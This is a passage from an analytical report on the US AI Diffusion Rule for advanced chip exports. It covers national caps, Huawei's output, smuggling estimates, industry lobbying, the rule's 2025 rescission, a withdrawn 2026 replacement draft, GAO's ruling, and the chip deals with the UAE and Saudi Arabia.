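That is a medium-sized data centre. Nvidia's planned research laboratory in northern Israel, which the Israeli press put at about 30 megawatts, could alone have held most of Israel's allocation. The Indian company Reliance planned a 3-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar, according to CSIS. If all its power went to racks like these, it could hold more than 80 allocations of that size.

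Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most powerful chips. But much of this capacity was for Chinese customers. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was due to lease 628 megawatts by 2027. A cap that stopped those leases would have hurt Malaysian landlords but also done what Washington wanted.

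Not all of these chips would have counted against a cap. Nscale is British, and Nebius, which built Israel's supercomputer, has its headquarters in Amsterdam, so both could have applied for universal status and installed chips outside the national allocations. They would then have faced the 7% limit. Nscale's contract with Microsoft covered about 200,000 chips in four countries, with just under 7% in Portugal. But Nscale planned to start in Portugal before Texas and Britain, so it might have broken the limit at first. CSIS thought India had some protection because American cloud companies accounted for much of its planned capacity.

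The caps would therefore have constrained a few countries, some of them soon. CSIS found that only four second-tier countries had more than 1 gigawatt of planned AI capacity, compared with nine of the 18 first-tier countries. The countries it identified as likely losers were all in Asia, the Gulf and Latin America, although European governments complained the most.

### Renting instead of owning

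Defenders of the rule doubted that a country needed many chips of its own. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded the week the rule came out, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research institute RAND, compared the cap with a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That machine, which models nuclear weapons and was then the fastest in the United States, has 44,000 chips. Any second-tier country could have imported enough chips to build one that size.

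This is a good answer for scientific research but a weaker one for a commercial cloud industry, because the allocation had to serve every large buyer in the country for three years.

Goodrich also argued that countries gain more from using AI than from hosting it. In his example, Thailand would get more for $5 billion by encouraging banks, hospitals and utilities to adopt AI than by building national data centres. The rule still allowed online access to American models. Wójtowicz and Zaręba worried that second-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models, but nearly all first-tier countries have to import them too.

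Renting computing power has drawbacks. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a theory that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its models so efficiently because its parent company had run its own servers for 15 years. Engineers who only rent have less chance to learn those skills. RAND's Lennart Heim accepted that renting also lets the supplier's government cut customers off, and said it would be wrong to pretend the rule had no drawbacks.

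### The companies' case

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft all lobbied against the rule before its release, according to Fortune (2025). They disagreed on what was wrong with it.

Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle predicted in a statement that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. His statement did not name Huawei or any other Chinese supplier. Finkle complained that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs, but gaming cards could still go to second-tier countries without a licence. Nvidia had an obvious interest in opposing the rule because it earned more abroad than in the United States, and 17% of its revenue came from China. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that Nvidia could not redirect all the lost sales to Western buyers, because the West was short of data-centre space.

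Oracle argued most forcefully that the rule would help China. Its executive vice-president, Glueck (2025), wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% "and hand it to the Chinese". He did not show how he reached 80%. The rule allowed substantial sales to the second tier, which had less than a quarter of the world's AI capacity. Even a complete ban on sales there would probably not have shrunk the market by 80%.

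A month later, Glueck (2025) argued more convincingly in *America Last?* that customers who could not get enough American chips could combine larger numbers of weaker ones, and that their spending would finance China's chip industry so that Beijing did not have to. He also wrote that a leaked draft of the rule had listed 20 favoured countries, including Switzerland and Poland, and asked what those two had done to be removed.

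Oracle had an unusually specific stake in the caps. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7% limit. ByteDance was also one of its biggest customers, according to Patel. Oracle has used the argument against other restrictions too. In *How we win*, Glueck (2026) warned that a bill on remote access to chips would put the United States on a path to second place in AI.

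Microsoft had less to lose. Patel and colleagues expected the big American cloud companies to stay comfortably within the limits on their worldwide capacity and to gain from restrictions on smaller rivals. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the security conditions for approved operators but objected to the caps and to placing friends such as Poland, Switzerland and India in the second tier. He called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" (quoted in Globes' *Microsoft*, 2025) and wrote that Beijing was already telling other countries that they could not rely on the United States (reported by Semafor, 2025). That may be true, but it does not show that those countries would buy from China or that China would have enough chips to supply them.

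### How many chips Huawei could have exported

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. In February, CSIS had cited a SemiAnalysis projection of 1.8 million by the end of the year. Kessler's agency was responsible for the controls, which gave him a reason to believe they were working. The SemiAnalysis projection may include chips from earlier years.

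Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Anthropic. That gives it a TPP of 780 × 16 = 12,480, about four-fifths of an H100's. If every chip in Kessler's estimate had been a 910C, Huawei's output would have come to

200,000 × 12,480 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 158,000 H100-equivalents.

If Huawei had exported its entire output, it could have matched the allocations of about three countries on Kessler's estimate, or up to 28 on the SemiAnalysis projection. Exports on the larger scale would have seriously challenged the rule, but Huawei was not free to export the chips because China needed them. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Those orders alone came to roughly 195,000 H100-equivalents, more than Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire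 output.

Foreign buyers had other reasons to hesitate. Huawei's 910C did half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Most AI developers also write their programs for Nvidia's software, and Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand would have the engineers to rewrite everything for Huawei's. He said nobody had found a data centre outside China with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents that ran on Chinese chips. Heim found that only two of roughly 260 AI models whose hardware was known had been trained on Huawei chips.

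Goodrich expected buyers who wanted to avoid licences to replace capped Nvidia chips with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was uncapped and good enough for running finished models.

Huawei tried to sell AI chips abroad in 2025, but only on a small scale. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, about 5% of one country's allocation under the rule, and withdrew the statement the next day. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal. By then BIS had dropped the rule, so these buyers had little reason to settle for less than they wanted. The Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*.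 That commitment shows which chips the Emirates preferred, but not what they would have done under a cap.

The companies' argument could become stronger with time. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would match nine or ten national allocations. Goodrich had said Beijing might use such an increase to supply a few prominent projects abroad, with Huawei chips freed up by Chinese companies buying Nvidia's for themselves. The January 2026 rule that eased H200 sales to China would make that easier. Heim thought the Diffusion Rule's most likely mistake was the assumption that China's weakness in 2025 would last, and Goodrich said Washington would have to reconsider the caps if China could make millions of comparable chips.

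For 2025, though, the evidence is fairly clear that Chinese suppliers could have served a few showcase customers but not replaced Nvidia across the second tier.

### Chips smuggled through third countries

Defenders of the rule thought the greater danger was that American chips would reach China through second-tier countries. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him it was under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information then interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

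Three groups have tried to estimate the total:

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order directly from server makers and divert part of what they receive. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of their orders on known cases where it could, guessed the rest within wide limits, and ran the model many times with different values. The median estimate was that smuggled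 chips made up 10% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled to China. The first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, discounted them for error, and scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each one probably sold, which gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into its estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

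The three estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for counting dealers. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Neither allegation had been proved in court when Epoch AI published. Its assumption about detection could also be far off, since it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. But even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is nearly six times a national allocation.

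The rule would have made both alleged schemes harder. The chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Malaysia's allocation. To import that many, Megaspeed would have had to become an approved operator, with inspections and a count of its chips twice a year. The front company in the Supermicro case would have needed a licence for any large order.

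Anthropic relied on such cases in April 2025 when it asked the Trump administration to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. It also wanted countries with strong security and export controls to be able to move up a tier. Anthropic had its own interest in the matter, since it competes for scarce chips, and it argued that the world could not supply large new data centres in the United States and abroad at the same time. One of its examples, a South Korean company that sent 53,000 chips to China for $12 million, did not fit. At about $230 each, these cannot have been top AI chips, and South Korea was in the first tier anyway.

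The rule capped chip exports to Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, but the Carnegie Endowment considered the risk of smuggling low in all four and proposed moving them to the favoured group. Carnegie's best argument for a worldwide rule was that smugglers move when controls tighten. After BIS restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and the next controls might push it to India or Latin America.

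That is a stronger reason to require licences and reports everywhere, so that officials can see where chips go, than to set a fixed limit on honest buyers. CNAS recommended measures that would work without caps, such as notifying BIS of every export and resale, software that lets owners prove where their chips are, and rewards for whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment suggested cutting the small-order exemption from 1,700 H100s to about 300, which would have closed a gap that the national caps left open.

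The caps fit better with Washington's other aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, described computing power as leverage over how AI spreads.

### Dependence on American technology

Governments might try to rely less on American technology even if the caps never limited their purchases, because Washington had shown that it could ration chips to loyal allies and might do so again. CSIS considered this the more serious risk. It expected capped countries to develop a "Third Way" instead of defecting to China or waiting for promotion to a higher tier. They would use simpler chips for particular tasks, some based on the free RISC-V design standard, and open models that anyone can download. These would not have to match Nvidia's products, only be good enough to make switching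 less burdensome than complying with American rules.

European and Swiss projects since then loosely fit this prediction. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories. In March a €240 million EU-backed project led from Barcelona began developing RISC-V processors. In September Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on the Alps supercomputer.

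But most of this began before the rule. The EU chose its first seven AI factories in December 2024 and had funded European processors since 2018, and the Swiss universities started their joint AI programme in 2023. The plans also involve buying many American chips, at least at first. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and no European company makes comparable ones for a gigafactory.

First-tier countries seem to have moved further from American suppliers than second-tier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if exclusion had been the main cause. France and Germany, both in the first tier, led the campaign for European digital sovereignty and held a summit on it in Berlin in November 2025. Denmark, also in the first tier, began replacing Microsoft's office software in its digital ministry that year, after Trump had threatened to take Greenland. Tariffs, the threat to Greenland and the American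 order in June 2026 to deny foreigners access to Anthropic's best models all gave governments reasons to worry about depending on American suppliers. The diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced, may have added to these worries, but its effect can't be separated from the others.

Poland's behaviour in early 2025 does not suggest that it was turning away from American suppliers. On 17 February, with the caps due to apply in May, Prime Minister Donald Tusk and Brad Smith announced in Warsaw that Microsoft would invest another 2.8 billion zloty in Polish data centres. Ten days later, Smith published his warning about countries turning to China.

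## How the rule was withdrawn, May 2025 to November 2026

The Trump administration took almost four months to decide what to do with the rule. At the end of April 2025, two weeks before exporters had to comply, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that American AI technology had to spread faster around the world and that government policy should support this (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Urges Trump to Change Rules for AI Chip Exports*, 2025). A week later, a source told Axios that the administration would scrap the rule and issue new guidance within a few months (*Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*, 2025). On 9 May, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "To win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*, 2025).

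### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS announced the rescission two days before the compliance date, in the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement at a later date.

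BIS gave two main reasons for withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". BIS thus adopted both the critics' word "tier" and the main complaint from Poland and Estonia.

BIS still treated smuggling as a problem when it announced the rule's withdrawal. The same day, it issued guidance on how to keep chips from being diverted, the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, and the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train and run models on American chips. Exporters no longer faced caps but were still supposed to look closely at their customers.

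The press release did not address the Biden administration's other aim, to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries. Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff at the Commerce Department, defended that aim in the New York Times article *For Trump, It's a New Era of Deal-Making With Tech's Most-Coveted Commodity*. He argued that cheap energy and capital abroad might lead companies to build more data centres outside the United States than inside it if there were no regulation.

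### Lobbying, allied protest and the preference for deals

The companies' influence is the easiest to trace. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), The New York Times reported that Sacks and Huang, who had not met before Sacks joined the administration, became close that spring. In White House meetings, Sacks repeated Huang's view that the best way to beat China was to flood the world with American technology. Five people who knew about the discussions said Sacks also opposed rules that would make it hard for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centres abroad.

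Sacks was still an investor, and the newspaper counted 449 companies he held stakes in that had ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the suggestion of a conflict of interest false and said he had formed his views by talking to many people. Nvidia said its main contact on chip sales abroad was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Lobbying alone doesn't explain the administration's chip policy in spring 2025, because Nvidia didn't always get what it wanted. In April, a month before dropping the diffusion rule, the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

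Allied protest probably mattered less than the press release implies. Sacks mentioned strained relationships with allies when he attacked the rule on X, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) named foreign governments and technology companies as strong opponents. But if offended allies had been the main concern, BIS could have added Switzerland, Poland and the other excluded EU states to the favoured list with a short amendment. Instead, it dropped the caps for every country, including many whose governments had hardly complained.

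The president's preference for deals fits the evidence best. Bloomberg Law reported on 8 May that the administration was drafting its own rules and would probably focus on direct negotiations with other countries. The Gulf agreements announced the same week as the withdrawal involved far more chips than a national cap allowed. When the administration drafted a replacement in early 2026, it proposed licences for buyers in every allied country and made investment in the United States a condition of the largest purchases. Neither Nvidia nor the allies had asked for that. Lobbying and protest gave the administration reasons to drop Biden's caps, but only an interest in bargaining also explains the replacement it drafted.

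### Four options for a replacement

On 8 May, while the decision was still unofficial, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment set out four courses that the administration could take:

| Option | What Washington would do | Carnegie's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Revised tiers | Keep three groups of countries but change the membership and limits | Still complex, with plenty of work for lawyers and compliance staff |
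| American monopoly | Require licences everywhere and refuse most of them, even for allies | The United States lacks the electricity to build everything at home, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls against China |
| Repeal without replacement | Return to the controls of 2024, or drop all those outside the embargoed countries | Smuggling would continue and Washington would lose leverage |
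| Country-by-country bargaining | Require licences everywhere and relax them in return for concessions | Too many negotiations and licence applications for the government to handle |

Carnegie wanted to revise the tiers by adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole of the EU to the favoured group and giving India a higher cap. Large American cloud companies would still have had to keep most of their computing power at home, but Carnegie would have dropped the 7% limit on any one second-tier country because it thought the 25% limit and the security conditions were enough.

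Some of the proposed changes would have tightened the rule. Carnegie proposed cutting the small-order exemption to about 300 H100s a year and then doubling it annually for three years, to 2,400 H100-equivalents. A smuggler's shell company would have faced a much lower limit at first and a higher one later.

Carnegie also wanted Washington to tell second-tier governments that promotion was possible in any agreement. It advised against specifying which reforms would earn promotion, since vagueness would preserve American bargaining power. This would have met only half of Poland's complaint, because the Polish government would have known that it could move up but still could not have looked up what it had to change.

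The warning about bargaining was based on how the government handles licences. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each vote to deny an application or attach conditions. If their staff disagree, the dispute can go to increasingly senior officials and, in theory, to the president. A large application can involve many rounds of questions to the company. The Biden administration had spent months on the G42 deal alone, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the Emirati government.

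Carnegie predicted that thousands of applications from every country, with no general policy to guide officials, would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". Governments might also trade access to chips for concessions of little value, such as larger purchases of American soybeans. The law firm Steptoe warned in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that separate agreements could fragment the controls and make it easier to divert chips to China.

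The administration combined two of the options. It did not enforce the rule, so companies in most countries could buy chips without a licence, as they could in 2024. It bargained with the Gulf states, where licences had been required since 2023. The events of 2025 did not test Carnegie's forecast, which assumed that BIS would enforce a worldwide licence requirement, but the draft of early 2026 would have.

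### The replacement draft of early 2026

BIS published no replacement in 2025. In July the administration had not decided whether to have one, and White House and Commerce Department officials were still arguing about the broader strategy, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. According to the government's agenda of planned regulations, however, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a more streamlined framework for the secure use of American AI technology abroad.

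On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, as Chemical Facility Security News noted the next day. A week later, Bloomberg and Reuters described a draft. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document for Reuters, reported that the requirements grew with the size of the purchase:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** A buyer could still need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.
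- **Up to 100,000 chips:** The buyer would need government-to-government assurances, as Saudi Arabia had already given.
- **Up to 200,000 chips:** American export-control officials could also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more:** Washington was considering a demand that the buyer's country invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gave a slightly different account. It measured orders in Nvidia GB300s, described the review of orders below 1,000 as expedited, and reported that the largest buyers would need both an investment commitment and talks between governments.

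No group of favoured countries was exempt. The draft would therefore have reversed the positions of Germany and Poland in an odd way. Counting in GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, the two rules compare as follows for companies buying chips for use at home:

| Order | German company, diffusion rule | Polish company, diffusion rule | Either company, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB300s | No licence | No licence if bought directly from abroad | Licence, unless both sides accepted the monitoring and software conditions |
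| 50,000 GB300s | No licence | Almost four times the national cap, so only an approved operator could have bought them | Licence, with government assurances |
| 200,000 GB300s | No licence | More than twice the 2027 quota of an approved Polish operator | Licence, with investment or security guarantees |

The German company would have lost its unrestricted access for orders of every size. The Polish company would have faced more paperwork for a small order but no fixed limit on a large one. An order of 200,000 GB300s has about 15 times the computing power of the old national cap. Poland had asked Washington to treat it like Germany, and the draft would have done so, mainly by tightening the rules for Germany.

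The investment condition also had no counterpart in the diffusion rule. Tom's Hardware pointed to recent licences for the United Arab Emirates, which required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. It calculated that the same terms would double the price of chips for other countries, which overstates the cost because the investor would own an asset that might earn a return. But a Polish data-centre company would still have needed twice the capital, and Poland has no sovereign wealth fund comparable to those of the Gulf.

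On 5 March, the Commerce Department responded on X to reports that it was returning to the diffusion rule. It said "We will not" and called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Gulf agreements.

The denial was fair about the draft's design, which had no country tiers or national caps. The document that Reuters saw also did not cover model weights. But the draft kept the diffusion rule's broadest feature, a worldwide licence requirement, and removed the exemption that had made it tolerable for 18 allies. Saif Khan, a national-security official under Biden who had moved to the think tank IFP, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion to China. But he thought its global reach was too broad and raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over allies more than security.

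BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. A US official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to promote American AI while protecting national security. *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the draft would have given Commerce's licensing office a large role in reviewing exports case by case. Carnegie had expected this arrangement to become backlogged, but no official has publicly given that as the reason for the withdrawal.

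Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. The program did not replace the withdrawn rule, and analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai treated it as a separate, parallel initiative.

### Unenforced but still law

The diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. A press release could not remove it, so BIS would have had to publish another regulation repealing or replacing it. A year after the announcement, BIS had not done so.

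This left exporters at legal risk. An American distributor that shipped 5,000 H100s to Warsaw in June 2025 without a licence would have violated the regulation, even though BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute. A new administration will take office in January 2029 and could, in principle, pursue that shipment until June 2030.

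The distributor could reply that it had relied on BIS's own announcement, and a court might well sympathise. But the risk extended beyond the exporter. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. The Polish data centre and its maintenance contractor would therefore have had reason to seek legal advice.

### GAO's decision of 12 May 2026

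Senator Elizabeth Warren's request to GAO, Congress's auditor, depended on the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast-track procedure to pass a resolution disapproving the rule. As the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains, the procedure needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so opponents cannot block it with a filibuster. The president can veto the resolution, but if it becomes law, the rule has no effect and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form.

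BIS had never submitted its press release to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO considered whether BIS should have done so, and first separated the two things BIS had announced.

The first was the plan to rescind the diffusion rule. GAO agreed with Commerce that there was nothing to review yet. One version of the press release described the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated", but Commerce explained that the department had only started the process, and GAO knew of no further steps.

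The order not to enforce the rule was different, because it took effect at once. GAO checked the order against the legal definition of a rule and found that it came from an agency, applied to all exporters, concerned future conduct and carried out a new policy. It therefore counted as a rule unless one of the law's exceptions applied.

The only exception seriously in dispute was for rules about an agency's own procedures, which need not be submitted if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited two GAO decisions on immigration, one about a 2018 policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally and the other about the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico. GAO replied that in both cases immigration law fixed the migrants' rights,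 and the agencies had changed only how they applied that law.

GAO also distinguished a 2024 decision on student loans. For 12 months, the Department of Education had suspended penalties for missed payments, but borrowers still owed the payments and interest kept accruing. BIS, by contrast, had set no end date, and exporters could act as though the licence, reporting and compliance requirements no longer applied.

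This is the most debatable step in the decision. The legal duty to obtain a licence had not formally changed, just as the borrowers' duty to pay had not. GAO considered how the regulation worked in practice, not just its text, which seems reasonable for a blanket policy that had already lasted a year. Commerce had also weakened its own argument that outsiders were not substantially affected by writing in its reply to GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

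GAO concluded that BIS had to submit the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it could take effect. Pillsbury warned its clients that the diffusion rule was therefore still legally in force and that no valid action had excused them from complying.

Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). By Senate custom, this can open the fast-track procedure even when an agency has submitted nothing. But GAO cannot compel an agency to comply, and Trump was unlikely to sign a resolution that revived Biden's caps. The decision gave the administration's critics a strong legal argument and exporters another reason for caution, but it did not change how BIS behaved. Less than three weeks later, BIS still described non-enforcement as its policy.

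### Chinese companies outside China

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* to deal with an unintended effect of how it had drafted the diffusion rule. The 2023 headquarters test covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated. When BIS wrote the diffusion rule, it moved the part of that test on the most powerful chips into the new section that required licences worldwide. In May 2025 it told officials not to enforce the diffusion rule and made no exception for the older requirement, which was now part of it.

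Malaysia had not been subject to a licence requirement before 2025, so only the headquarters test prevented a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur from buying H100s without a licence. An exporter who read the press release literally could have concluded that BIS had stopped enforcing that test too.

BIS wrote that its non-enforcement policy covered only sales to buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, it added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. BIS was now enforcing one part of a paragraph in the diffusion rule but not the rest of that paragraph.

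The clarification came more than a year after the announcement. BIS did not say whether any exporter had shipped chips to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime, but it cited its procedure for companies that want to report their own violations. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners and to consider whether they had anything to disclose. BIS also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, "until further notice".

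The mismatch between the regulations and their enforcement lasted until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for the Gulf, Central Asia and the embargoed countries.

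## Chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the main test of bargaining country by country. BIS had required licences for chip exports to both since 2023, which gave Washington leverage. President Trump announced the two agreements during a tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the week BIS dropped the diffusion rule. Each country would get far more American chips. In return, it would invest in the United States, accept American security conditions and limit its ties to Chinese suppliers. The Emirates also agreed that American companies would run most of the new computing capacity.

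### The Abu Dhabi campus and the reported allowance

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it and American companies would operate the data centres, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers" would have access to the computing power. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that a site of this size could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (The National, 2025).

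The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The partners planned to finish the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026.

The Commerce Department did not say how many chips the Emirates could buy. The usual figure, 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, comes from unnamed people who described a draft to reporters. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that one-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the Emirates. Freifeld reported the same numbers and a possible extension to 2030 in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. Her sources added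 that a working group would later decide which chips counted as advanced and what security the data centres needed, so the two governments had announced the campus before settling these questions.

During a March 2025 visit to Washington by Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser and chairman of G42, the Emirates made the first commitment of the bargain, pledging to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. Spread over ten years, that is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output.

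### Six months from announcement to licence

BIS issued licences for American companies first and for G42 last:

- **September 2025:** Microsoft received licences to ship GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 A100s. Under licences from the Biden administration it had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, according to Microsoft.
- **October 2025:** Nvidia received licences to supply American companies with data centres in the Emirates. None of these chips were for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.
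- **19 November 2025:** G42 received approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Saudi Arabia's Humain received approval for the same number, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

Microsoft's figure is easy to misread because the A100 is an old chip. By total processing performance (TPP), 60,400 A100s equal only about 5,000 GB300s or 19,000 H100s.

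Some of the delay was deliberate. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* reports that Washington approved the October licences after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. Trump's position was also unclear. When Microsoft announced its licences in early November, the headline of Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that he had said such chips would not leave the country.

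### Standing approval in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates from the missile-technology group D:4 to A:5, the trusted group that includes Germany and Poland. The change largely ended case-by-case decisions on shipments to the Emirates, which belong to none of the four export-control regimes. BIS cited the country's progress on export controls, its defence partnership with Washington and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as reasons for the move.

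The new status is narrower than Germany's or Poland's. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), only listed recipients can get advanced AI chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

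Any other buyer in the Emirates still needs a licence or a place on the list. The commerce secretary must decide each request to join within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications also go to the Departments of Defense and Energy. The new procedure doesn't require consulting either department, although some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 would fully separate from China.

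G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then, but did not explain what that would involve. G42, whose owners include Emirati state funds and the ruling family, could presumably move its headquarters, but Washington would learn little from the move about who controls the company.

The list sets no maximum number of chips for any recipient and no security standard for data centres, although the general bans on dangerous users and uses still apply.

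### What the Emirates had received by late 2026

The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, a year after the announcement. He presumably meant the first batch under the new agreement, because Microsoft had been importing chips for years. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* does not give the batch's size or recipient.

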